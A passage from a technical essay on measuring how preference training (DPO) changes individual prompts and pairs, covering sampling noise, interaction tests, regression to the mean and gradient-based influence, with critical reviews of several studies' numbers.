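| 100 × 100 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

For a fixed total number of answers, using more prompts with fewer answers each improves the estimate of the mean effect but makes the estimate for each prompt noisier. The variance of true effects is easiest to estimate when the noise variance is about as large as the true variance, which here takes about 17 answers per prompt. A pilot with a few dozen prompts can give rough estimates of both variances.

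When the prompts are fixed, as in most benchmarks, sampling extra answers per prompt is often worthwhile. Wang found that when two models were compared on the same questions, sampling answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest difference a paired comparison could detect was about 8 points with one answer per problem, and between 2 and 4 points when averaging over many answers.

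Reliable labels for individual prompts take many more samples. For their difficulty labels, Chakma and colleagues predicted an agreement of 0.63 between repeated evaluations with 8 answers per prompt and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 answers, and 0.90 about 242. They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 answers before collecting the data, and both results fell within the predicted intervals. The exact numbers depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so they do not apply to other panels.

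In the same study, with 32 answers per prompt, two evaluations of one checkpoint disagreed about 81% as much as evaluations of models trained with different seeds. Much of what looked like seed variation was therefore sampling noise. Generating more answers takes far less compute than training another model, so it makes sense to resample one checkpoint until its measured effects are repeatable before training models with more seeds to see whether those effects recur.

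## Finding out which kinds of examples changed

A list of examples that improved or got worse is of limited use without knowing what they have in common. To find this out, an evaluator sorts the panel into groups and compares the average effect in each. If a developer learns that training improved answers about code and harmed answers about medicine, they know which data to add and which users to warn.

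### Traits that training cannot change

Good traits to group examples by include the prompt's topic, the lengths of the two responses in a preference pair, the pair's policy margin under the starting model, and the share of raters who agreed with its label, because training can't alter them. The length of the trained model's answer is a bad choice because training can change it. If training lengthened the answers it improved, long answers would look like the successful group, but nobody could have identified those prompts before training.

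The evaluator should also set the boundaries between groups before looking at the effects. Someone who tries several cutoffs for "long" and keeps the one with the largest contrast will find a contrast in almost any data.

For some traits, we can predict which examples should change more. Ideal DPO training would widen the gap much more on pairs where nearly all raters agree than on disputed pairs, so a larger effect on disputed pairs would need explaining.

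Traits can also be correlated. If coding prompts have the longest responses, an apparent effect of topic may be due to length. To separate the two, the evaluator can compare topics among pairs of similar length or include both traits in one regression.

### Testing the difference between groups

Suppose coding prompts gain 0.20 on average and writing prompts gain 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.08. The difference between the two gains is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.11, so we can't conclude from these data that the groups differ at all. Only the coding gain is significant at the 5% level, but that doesn't establish that training helped only with code.

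Statisticians call a test of the difference itself an interaction test. With one effect $d_i$ per example, it takes a single regression:

$$d_i = \alpha + \gamma\, g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for writing prompts, $\alpha$ is the average effect on writing prompts, and $\gamma$ is the difference in average effect between the two groups. The null hypothesis is that $\gamma$ is zero.

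The name comes from studies in which each person receives only one treatment. *HTE I*, a tutorial chapter on treatment effects that differ between people, uses a survey in which each person was randomly assigned a question about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The wording changed the share of "yes" answers by 38 percentage points in one political group and by 26 points in the other. The difference of 11 points, with a standard error of 1 point, is the regression coefficient on the product of wording and group.

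Interaction tests need large panels. If a panel is split into two equal groups and the effects vary equally within each, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall mean. Detecting a difference as large as the mean effect therefore takes four times as many examples as detecting the mean effect.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. When no group differs, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which is safe but often too strict. The Romano-Wolf correction resamples all the test statistics together to account for the correlations between them. In the survey example, which compares seven groups with an eighth, one comparison has a corrected p-value of 0.078 under Bonferroni and 0.036 under Romano-Wolf. Both methods limit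 the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure usually suits an exploratory search through many groups better because it allows a small share of false alarms.

An evaluator without a hypothesis can find one in the data, as long as they test it on different data. They can use one half of the panel to look for groups with unusual effects and the other half to estimate the effects in those groups. All variants of a template should go into the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first. A causal tree automates the search by repeatedly splitting the examples on whichever trait best separates their effects. *HTE I* warns against reading much into the traits a tree splits on, since it may split on length only because length is correlated with topic.

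### Training on one kind of preference at a time

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) grouped pairs of responses by the likely reason for the user's choice. They used 18,319 single-turn English conversations from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. They gave GPT-4o both responses and the user's choice, and had it list likely reasons, such as conciseness or humour. They then merged similar reasons and kept the 21 categories that each applied to at least 1% of conversations. To check GPT-4o's reasons, they showed 50 people conversations along with a list of possible reasons. The raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time.

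They then ran DPO separately for each category, using half of its pairs, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A judge scored answers to the prompts in the other half against three desired and three undesired criteria for that category. The paper reports a significant improvement in roughly 40% of cases, but its results table shows significant gains in 14 of the 42 combinations of model and category, or 33%. Adding the three significant losses brings the total to 17, or 40%.

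Vodrahalli and colleagues give three reasons why more categories did not improve. First, they trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and which often works better for style than for facts. Second, some categories had few examples. Third, all runs used the same training settings, which probably did not suit every category. The table shows how well the first two reasons explain the results. Its numbers of training pairs are calculated from the size of each category.

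| Category | Training pairs, approximately | Qwen2 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4,400 | not significant | −0.22 |
| Accuracy | 2,600 | not significant | not significant |
| Conciseness | 1,400 | +0.59 | +0.74 |
| Engagement | 1,000 | +0.53 | +0.58 |
| Humour | 130 | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Direction (guidance on what to do) | 110 | not significant | −0.31 |

The contrast between style and facts fits the results for accuracy, conciseness and humour. A shortage of examples explains less, because humour improved in both models with about 130 training pairs, while clarity got worse in one model with 4,400 pairs. Nobody has tested whether other settings would have helped.

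The paper does not mention correcting for its 42 tests, about two of which would be significant by chance if training had no effect. If the published intervals are 95% intervals and the estimates are roughly normal, nine of the 17 changes (seven gains and the two losses in the table) remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. All 17 remain significant at a false discovery rate of 10%. Training clearly had an effect in some categories, but the smaller gains are less certain.

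These results show which preferences a model can learn from data selected to teach them, but not which categories would gain in an ordinary run on mixed data, where updates from different categories change the same weights and can conflict. To find out, an evaluator could train once on pairs from every category, then compare the categories on held-out pairs. Vodrahalli and colleagues have released their category labels, so others could do this without repeating the annotation.

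### Training on two objectives in turn

Bhandari and colleagues came closer to answering the per-example question in their two-stage experiments, because they followed the same held-out pairs from one stage to the next. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on the two objectives in both orders, for four datasets.

The datasets differ in how their two objectives relate. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs share less than 1% of their prompts. HelpSteer2 has ratings of each response on several attributes. Bhandari and colleagues built one set of pairs from the verbosity ratings and another from the coherence ratings, requiring the two responses' ratings to differ by at least one point on a five-point scale. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn. UltraFeedback supplied pairs for instruction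 following and honesty, which tend to occur together.

Each stage was one pass through the data, with beta at 0.3. The table shows how results on the first objective changed while the model trained on the second, with reward margins measured relative to the original Llama model. The last two columns show the change in per-token policy margins from the end of the first stage to the end of the second. Positive numbers are gains, whereas the paper reports gains as negative.

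| Dataset | First objective → second | Reward margin on the first objective | Relative preference accuracy | Mean change per token | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.013 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.042 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | +0.023 | 60.9% |
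| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | +0.004 | 43.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | +0.080 | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.024 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions → honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | +0.314 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | +0.332 | 78.3% |

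Bhandari and colleagues conclude that later training does not simply erase earlier preferences, and the table supports this. In HH-RLHF, the model lost part of what it had learned. In UltraFeedback, training on one objective clearly helped the other, since training on instructions alone had already raised the reward margin on honesty pairs to 7.5.

### Where the mean and the share disagree

After harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean reward margin on helpfulness pairs almost doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230, but accuracy, the share of pairs ahead of the original model, fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. A net total of about 100 of the 1,000 pairs dropped back to or below their starting point, while others gained enough to raise the mean. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign and conclude that helpfulness got worse. It did get worse on many pairs, but the rise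 in the mean is equally valid evidence, and the two results together point to large gains on a minority of pairs.

An evaluator can look for that minority with the dataset's separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, by splitting the helpfulness pairs according to whether the more helpful response is also the safer one. If harmlessness training mainly taught the model to prefer safe responses, margins should have grown where the labels agree and shrunk where they conflict. The paper does not report this split, but the explanation is plausible. Training on helpfulness alone moved 73.5% of the harmlessness pairs in the right direction, so the two labels probably agree more often than not.

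The HelpSteer2 run that trained on coherence and then verbosity shows a milder version of the same problem. The mean per-token margin rose slightly, although most coherence pairs got worse. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that verbosity training did not affect coherence.

In both HelpSteer2 runs, the reward margin fell while the mean per-token margin rose. Differences in response length can produce this result because the reward margins use summed log-probabilities. The reward margins can't use per-token averages, although an appendix to the paper describes the evaluation as using them. With beta at 0.3, a reward margin of 16.9 means that the gap between the two log-probabilities widened by 56, far too much for a per-token average.

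### One seed and no intervals

All eight runs used the same training seed, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. One entry in a summary table reads "n.s.", presumably for "not significant", without naming a test.

The published counts show how much the choice of pairs could matter. The shares of 47.5% for harmlessness in HH-RLHF and 51.3% for helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF are compatible with an even split. But the fall in accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4% is too large for the choice of pairs to explain. McNemar's test gives a z of 3.6 even if as many pairs switched between correct and incorrect as these two accuracies allow.

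This analysis doesn't account for variation between seeds. The large gains in UltraFeedback appear in both orders, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain them. But a mean change of 0.004 could easily have the opposite sign in another run.

### Looking for a cause in the gradients

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective directly opposed the first. At five to eight points in the second stage, they computed the gradient of each objective's loss and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of −1 would mean that the objectives push the weights in opposite directions. The average cosines lay between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The researchers suggest that the changes came from drift or from differences in the strength of the two objectives, but describe this evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

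The cosine is weak evidence even for that. In the UltraFeedback run that trained on honesty second, the cosine was only +0.004, yet the reward margin on instruction pairs rose from 8.2 to 15.1. So a cosine close to zero can accompany a large effect on the other objective. Each gradient is also an average over a batch, so pairs that the update helps and pairs that it harms can cancel out.

In a second measurement, the direction in which the LoRA weights moved was again at right angles to the weights at the end of the first stage. This result was almost guaranteed, because those weights were still mostly random starting values, and almost any update is at right angles to those. Half of the matrices in a LoRA adapter start with random values and the other half with zeros. With the usual initialisation, the squared entries of each random matrix add up to about 10.67. This adapter has 224 such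 matrices, so the random values alone have a norm of √(224 × 10.67), or 48.9. The norms reported after the first stage are almost the same, at 48.8 to 49.4.

### Sorting pairs by their margin

To see which pairs changed most, Bhandari and colleagues sorted them by per-token margin at the end of the first stage and divided them into quarters. The lowest quarter contains the pairs where the model favoured the chosen response least. The table shows each quarter's average change during the second stage, with gains again shown as positive numbers.

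| Dataset | First objective → second | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
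| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions → honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

Bhandari and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that later training acts selectively. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training did the most damage to the helpfulness pairs the model had been most confident about, while in UltraFeedback the most confident pairs gained the most. But they sorted the pairs by first-stage margin and also measured the change from that margin, which can create such patterns by itself.

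### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model answers each of many prompts correctly half the time, and training changes nothing. An evaluator samples ten answers to each prompt before training and labels a prompt difficult if three or fewer are right. The difficult prompts average 26% correct in this first sample and about 50% in a new sample after training, so they seem to have gained 24 points.

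This is regression to the mean. A group selected for its extreme first measurements contains many examples whose luck was extreme, and that luck does not repeat. *Regression to the mean*, a tutorial published in 2005, notes that the effect becomes more noticeable (*Regression to the mean*, 2005)

 as measurement error grows, and when analysts follow up only a group that they selected by its starting value. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives an example from a health plan. Among chronically ill members, the fifth with the highest costs averaged $20,000 to $27,000 in one year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next, although the plan had no programme to reduce their costs. Average costs in the lowest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

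For normally distributed measurements with the same spread both times, the expected fall in a group selected from the top is

$$C\,\sigma\,(1-\rho)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the first measurement, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two measurements, and $C$ is the group's average distance above the mean in standard deviations. For the top quarter, $C$ is 1.27.

For margins on fixed pairs, the luck comes from the training seed. Suppose the lasting differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 1, and each of two measurements adds independent run noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $\sigma$ is 1.12 and $\rho$ is 0.8, so the top quarter falls by 0.28 without any real change. The lowest quarter rises by the same amount, and the two middle quarters each move 0.07 towards the mean. The formula can understate these shifts when the data are skewed. In an untreated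 control group, Linden found that the patients with the lowest health scores gained 8.3 points, while the formula predicted 3.4.

The coherence pairs in HelpSteer2 show this pattern, with a gain in the lowest quarter, a loss in the highest and small changes in between. Regression to the mean could also have contributed to the losses on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, where the average loss was 0.042. The lowest quarter did 0.042 better than that average, and the highest did 0.051 worse. Regression cannot have produced the gain in UltraFeedback's highest quarter, because it would have lowered those margins.

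### Noise that the next stage inherits

The calculation assumed fresh noise in each measurement, but the second stage started from the weights that the first had produced. If a lucky data order gave a pair a high margin in the first stage, the model carried that margin into the second. Let $\mu_i$ be the lasting margin of pair $i$, $e_i$ the noise from the first stage, $u_i$ the new noise from the second, and $\lambda$ the share of the first noise that survives:

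$$m_i^{(1)} = \mu_i + e_i, \qquad m_i^{(2)} = \mu_i + \lambda e_i + u_i$$

The top quarter's expected fall is then 0.28 × (1 − λ), which is zero if all the noise survives (λ = 1) and about 0.06 if 80% does (λ = 0.8). Regression to the mean is therefore a weaker explanation for the losses in HH-RLHF than it would be for two separately trained models, though we can't tell how much weaker from a single seed.

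Inherited noise also affects the standard remedies, including the statistician Oldham's proposal to plot the change against the average of the two measurements instead of against the first. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that the correlation in this plot is zero whenever both measurements have the same variance. But if the second stage keeps the old noise and adds its own, the variance grows, and high-margin pairs appear to have gained more. The table gives the correlations for the same numbers as before, with no real change in any pair.

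| Change plotted against | Fresh noise in each stage | All first-stage noise survives, and the second stage adds as much again |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage margin | −0.32 | 0 |
| Average of both margins | 0 | +0.22 |
| First-stage margin from another seed | 0 | 0 |

Only the last method works in both cases. The evaluator trains the first stage twice, sorts the pairs by their margins in one run and measures the change in the other. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) examined the medical equivalent, which uses a second measurement taken close to the first. They found that this method makes real relationships look weaker than they are, because the sorting variable still contains noise. In this example, the measured slope would be a fifth smaller than the real one.

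Sorting by the original model's margins requires no extra training, and those margins contain no run noise. But it answers a different question, which is whether the change depends on how the model treated the pairs before preference training. For success rates and judge's scores, the evaluator can sort the prompts by one batch of starting answers and use another to measure the change.

Chiolero and colleagues got the most accurate results from two measurements with a method by Blomqvist, which corrects the slope $b$ of a regression of change on starting value:

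$$b_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{b + k}{1 - k}$$

Here $k$ is the share of the starting variance that is noise, which is 0.2 in the example. With fresh noise, the uncorrected slope is −0.2, and the correction brings it to the true value of zero. With fully inherited noise, the uncorrected slope is already zero, and the correction wrongly changes it to +0.25. The method therefore suits repeated samples or separately trained models, but not successive stages of one run.

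An evaluator can also measure regression to the mean directly. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale*, a study of drugs that prevent breathing problems during exercise, did this with 45 participants who took a placebo in two separate tests. The slope of change on starting value was −0.15 between the placebo tests and −0.69 with the drug, so regression to the mean could explain only a small part of the drug result. In sequential training, the equivalent is a control second stage that starts from the same checkpoint and trains on pairs with randomly swapped labels. If the top quarter loses as much in the control run, the second objective did not cause the loss.

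Such checks are often missing even in fields that have discussed the problem for decades. In *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 102 health studies of change. About half adjusted for the starting value, most of the others did not, and few in either group justified their choice.

### When every margin stretches

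The UltraFeedback gains could also come from a proportional increase in every margin. If the second stage multiplied every margin by 1.5, quarters with average margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.6 would gain 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.80, with most of the gain in the top quarter. A model that became more confident in all its existing preferences would produce roughly this pattern without learning anything specific about the top pairs. Shrinking every margin by the same proportion would lower the top quarter most, as in HH-RLHF.

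Pure stretching would make negative margins more negative. The lowest quarter in UltraFeedback gained slightly in both orders, so if its average margin was below zero, training must also have shifted the margins upwards. The paper doesn't give the average first-stage margin in each quarter, so readers can't check how well stretching fits the results.

The same problem arose in stroke research. According to the proportional recovery rule, most patients regain about 70% of the movement they could regain. Critics argued that the evidence for the rule was partly an artefact of relating patients' change to the starting scores from which it was calculated. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) first tested whether the relationship was an artefact, then compared the rule with other models by how well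 each predicted patients whose data had not been used to fit it. The rule held up against the alternatives in several datasets.

For preference pairs, the evaluator can fit three models to part of the panel and compare their errors on the rest:

| Model | Second-stage margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gain | $m^{(1)} + a$ | Every pair gains the same amount |
| Proportional | $a + c\,m^{(1)}$ | All margins stretch or shrink by the same factor |
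| Separate quarters | $m^{(1)} + a_q$ | Each quarter $q$ has its own gain |

A fourth model, with its own $a$ and $c$ in each quarter, shows whether the factor differs between quarters. If it predicts no better than the proportional model, the top quarter gained more only because its margins were already larger. Noise in the first-stage margins biases $c$ downwards when the second stage does not inherit it, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with another seed. Judge scores and success rates also have a ceiling, which is why Goldsmith and colleagues included one in their simulations. A response that starts at 9 out of 10 can gain only one point, so small gains among the best responses may be due to the scale rather than the training.

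## Tracing the change back to training pairs

Even when a few evaluated prompts account for most of a gain, many training pairs may have contributed to it. A few training pairs can also produce a gain that is spread across many prompts.

### Concentrated effects and concentrated causes

Suppose a model trains on four pairs and an evaluator measures the effect on four prompts. Assume for now that the effect on each prompt is the sum of what the four pairs contributed. Two hypothetical runs, F and G, both have a mean gain of 0.5.

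| Run F | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Total from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pair 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect on this prompt | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

| Run G | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Total from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
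| Pair 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on this prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

In run F, only prompt 1 improved, but all four pairs contributed equally to the gain. This could happen if every pair was about database queries and only prompt 1 asked for one. In run G, every prompt improved by the same amount, but pair 1 caused all of the gain, perhaps by teaching the model to put the answer first. An ordinary evaluation fills in only the bottom row of each table. Filling in the right-hand column requires knowing how training on each pair changed the model.

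### The weight of a pair in the DPO gradient

The DPO loss on a pair with reward margin $\rho$ is $-\log\sigma(\rho)$, and the derivative of $\log\sigma(\rho)$ is $\sigma(-\rho)$. Within the reward margin, only the current model's policy margin depends on the weights being trained, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

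A training step moves the weights against this gradient, which widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The factor $\sigma(-\rho)$ scales the pair's contribution to the step.

| Reward margin | Weight |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 |
| 0 (every pair at the start) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

A pair that training has moved the wrong way, to a reward margin of −3, gets 20 times the weight of a pair at 3. The weight depends on how far the pair has moved, regardless of whether the model ranks it correctly. For example, if the reference model favors the rejected response by 50 and beta is 0.1, narrowing that gap by 30 raises the reward margin to 3 and lowers the weight to 0.05, although the rejected response is still ahead by 20. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues saw so few wrong rankings corrected.

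The size of the gradient also depends on the bracketed term. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have larger gradients. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty add almost nothing, and any opening words that the two responses share cancel exactly. Before multiplying by beta, a long pair with a weight of 0.05 and a bracketed term of size 100 has a gradient of size 5, while a short pair with a weight of 0.5 and a term of size 5 has a gradient of only 2.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, describes a related problem with rejected responses that are easy to tell from the chosen one. The loss on such a pair is small, but the part of the gradient from the rejected response can still be disproportionately large.

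### How training on one pair changes other examples

All examples share the same model weights, so a step on one pair also changes the others. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on training pair $u$, the policy margin of another pair $o$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta m(o) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\rho_u)\;\nabla_\theta m(o)\cdot\nabla_\theta m(u)$$

The dot product at the end is positive if the same change in weights widens both margins, negative if it widens one and narrows the other, and zero if the pairs do not affect each other. For example, if $\eta\beta$ is 0.01, the training pair has a weight of 0.5, and its dot product with itself is 100, its margin grows by 0.5. The margin of a similar pair whose dot product with the training pair is 40 grows by 0.2, and the margin of a conflicting pair with a dot product of −20 shrinks by 0.1.

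Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed this idea for the model's predictions themselves. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result, a step on prompt $x$ with response $y$ changes the log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x', x)\;\mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the direction in which the loss pushes the model's raw output scores on the training prompt. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that alters the scores on $x$ also alters those on $x'$. The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, which is necessary because raising one token's probability lowers the others'. The formula applies directly to a single predicted token, but whole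 responses require a more complex version.

Ren and Sutherland use this framework to suggest why a fine-tuned model sometimes hallucinates by answering one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another. They also use it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses the model did not write can make even the chosen responses less likely.

An evaluator could add up these small changes over every step of a run and fill in a table like those for runs F and G. However, most developers use optimizers that rescale each weight's update according to past gradients, so a pair's contribution is not exactly proportional to its gradient. The entries would also describe only how the actual run reached its result. They wouldn't show what would have happened without a given pair, because leaving it out would have changed every later step.

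### When a few pairs dominate the gradient

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly pairs contribute to the gradient. They trained Pythia 2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using its safety labels. For each pair in a batch, they computed the squared length of the gradient, which they call its energy, and tracked the share of the total that came from the top 30% of pairs. That share was fairly low early in training and then rose. As it rose, reward margins and accuracy on validation pairs stopped improving or got worse. They plot the trend but don't give the values.

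They explain the trend with a short proof. Suppose a share $\eta$ of pairs (the symbol here is not the learning rate) have reward margins of $-m$ or less and the rest have margins of $m$ or more. If both groups have bracketed terms of similar size, the ratio of their energies is

$$\frac{E_{\text{negative}}}{E_{\text{positive}}} \ge \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,e^{2m}$$

If 5% of pairs are in the negative group, that group supplies at least 28% of the energy when $m$ is 1 and at least 95% when $m$ is 3. We should therefore expect concentration once the model has learned most pairs but keeps failing on a few.

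Energy ignores direction, though, so the pairs with the most energy may not have the most influence on the model. Suppose a batch has 95 pairs whose gradients have length 1 and all point the same way, and 5 pairs whose gradients have length 10 and are at right angles to the others and to one another. The five account for 84% of the energy, but their gradients sum to a vector of length about 22, while the other 95 sum to one of length 95.

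The diagnostic run also lasted three passes through the data, whereas the paper's main experiments used one. Liu and colleagues ran the longer version to show how concentration develops, and compared it with a single pass of their own method. A single pass of ordinary DPO may produce less concentration.

Changing the training pairs' weights and measuring the results gives better evidence of their influence. CompassDPO partly caps the highest losses in each batch. After the first 30% of training, it also mixes in a loss with swapped labels for a few pairs whose reward margins are strongly negative. On the safety test set, a judge found ordinary DPO's responses safer than the dataset's chosen response 44% of the time, compared with 60% for CompassDPO. A safety classifier flagged 57% of ordinary DPO's responses as unsafe, compared with 13% of CompassDPO's. Dr.DPO, an existing method that reduces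 sensitivity to high-loss pairs without adjusting individual labels, came close to CompassDPO, with 57% of responses judged safer and 17% flagged as unsafe.

High-loss pairs therefore had a large influence in this setting, and much of it was harmful. Many may have had the wrong label. In a run on Llama 3.2 3B, 1,469 training pairs had their labels swapped to some degree, and a separate reward model disagreed with the original label on 1,328 of them (90%). But some high-loss pairs were evidently useful, because removing high-loss pairs from the batch altogether made the model worse on tests of knowledge and conversation and made it refuse more harmless requests. None of these experiments shows which evaluated prompts each group of pairs affected.

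### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Other researchers have tried to predict which data will matter. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them with a reward model. They used the Bradley-Terry model to convert these scores into the probability that each response is preferred to each of the others. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of these probabilities, which average one half, and it can range from 0 to 0.25. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the answers are all alike. A request for help with hacking can produce both refusals and instructions, so its variance is high.

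Guo and colleagues prove that the length of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This is a weak constraint, since cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit only by a factor of 10. The limit is also only a maximum, so high variance does not guarantee a large gradient.

Applying the theorem to DPO on labelled pairs has a more basic problem. The theorem calculates preference variance from the model's own implicit rewards. These are all zero at the start of training, so every preference probability is one half and the variance is zero. The theorem would therefore imply a zero gradient on every prompt, yet every pair in real DPO starts with a weight of 0.5. They differ because the proof draws both responses at random from the model without using the labels, so their gradients cancel on average. A second theorem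 uses the reward model's variance instead but adds several error terms. If these add up to more than 0.25, the largest possible variance, they can outweigh any difference between prompts.

The case for preference variance therefore depends on the experiments. This table shows the win rates, in percent, of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on parts of UltraFeedback.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
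|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% of prompts, original labels | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All prompts, original labels | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Top half, labelled by a reward model | 36.2 | 40.9 | 32.2 |
| Random half, labelled by a reward model | 34.9 | 39.3 | 31.0 |
| Bottom half, labelled by a reward model | 34.8 | 38.6 | 30.7 |

Training on the top 10% of prompts beat training on the full dataset by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Guo and colleagues give standard errors of 1 to 2 points for their results, so none of these leads is clearly different from zero without a paired analysis. The comparison also lacks a model trained on a random 10% of prompts, which would show whether choosing by variance did better than choosing at random. Each model trained for two passes over its own data, so the one trained on all prompts took about ten times as many steps.

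The experiments on halves are more convincing evidence for the ordering, because the top half beat the bottom half in all 12 comparisons across two models, two datasets and three measures. In the runs shown here, though, the bottom half still produced 86 to 88% of the top half's gain over the starting model.

### Removing pairs that are too difficult

For their method, Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by held-out loss, their substitute for the learned step, and trained only on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B's win rate was 28.9% with Selective DPO and 12.5% with ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B's win rates were 25.3% and 15.5%, respectively.

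Part of the gain comes from longer responses, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method favours. Correcting for length reduces the gains from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues also took the ordinary DPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may explain some of the gain. However, their own runs on four models also did better without the difficult pairs, whether the easy pairs came in random order or from easiest to hardest.

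Swapping the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, to test whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, did not help. This rules out that nearly all those labels were wrong, but not that many were. If 30% were wrong, swapping all of them would correct that 30% and make the other 70% wrong. Changing the learning rate, or mixing random pairs into each batch to prevent forgetting, did not help either.

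Gao and colleagues think that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. They ran each model size ten times, but they used only one dataset of about 7,000 pairs and estimated the best share from a fitted curve. The result still shows that the same pair can harm one model and help another.

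### Are easy or hard pairs better?

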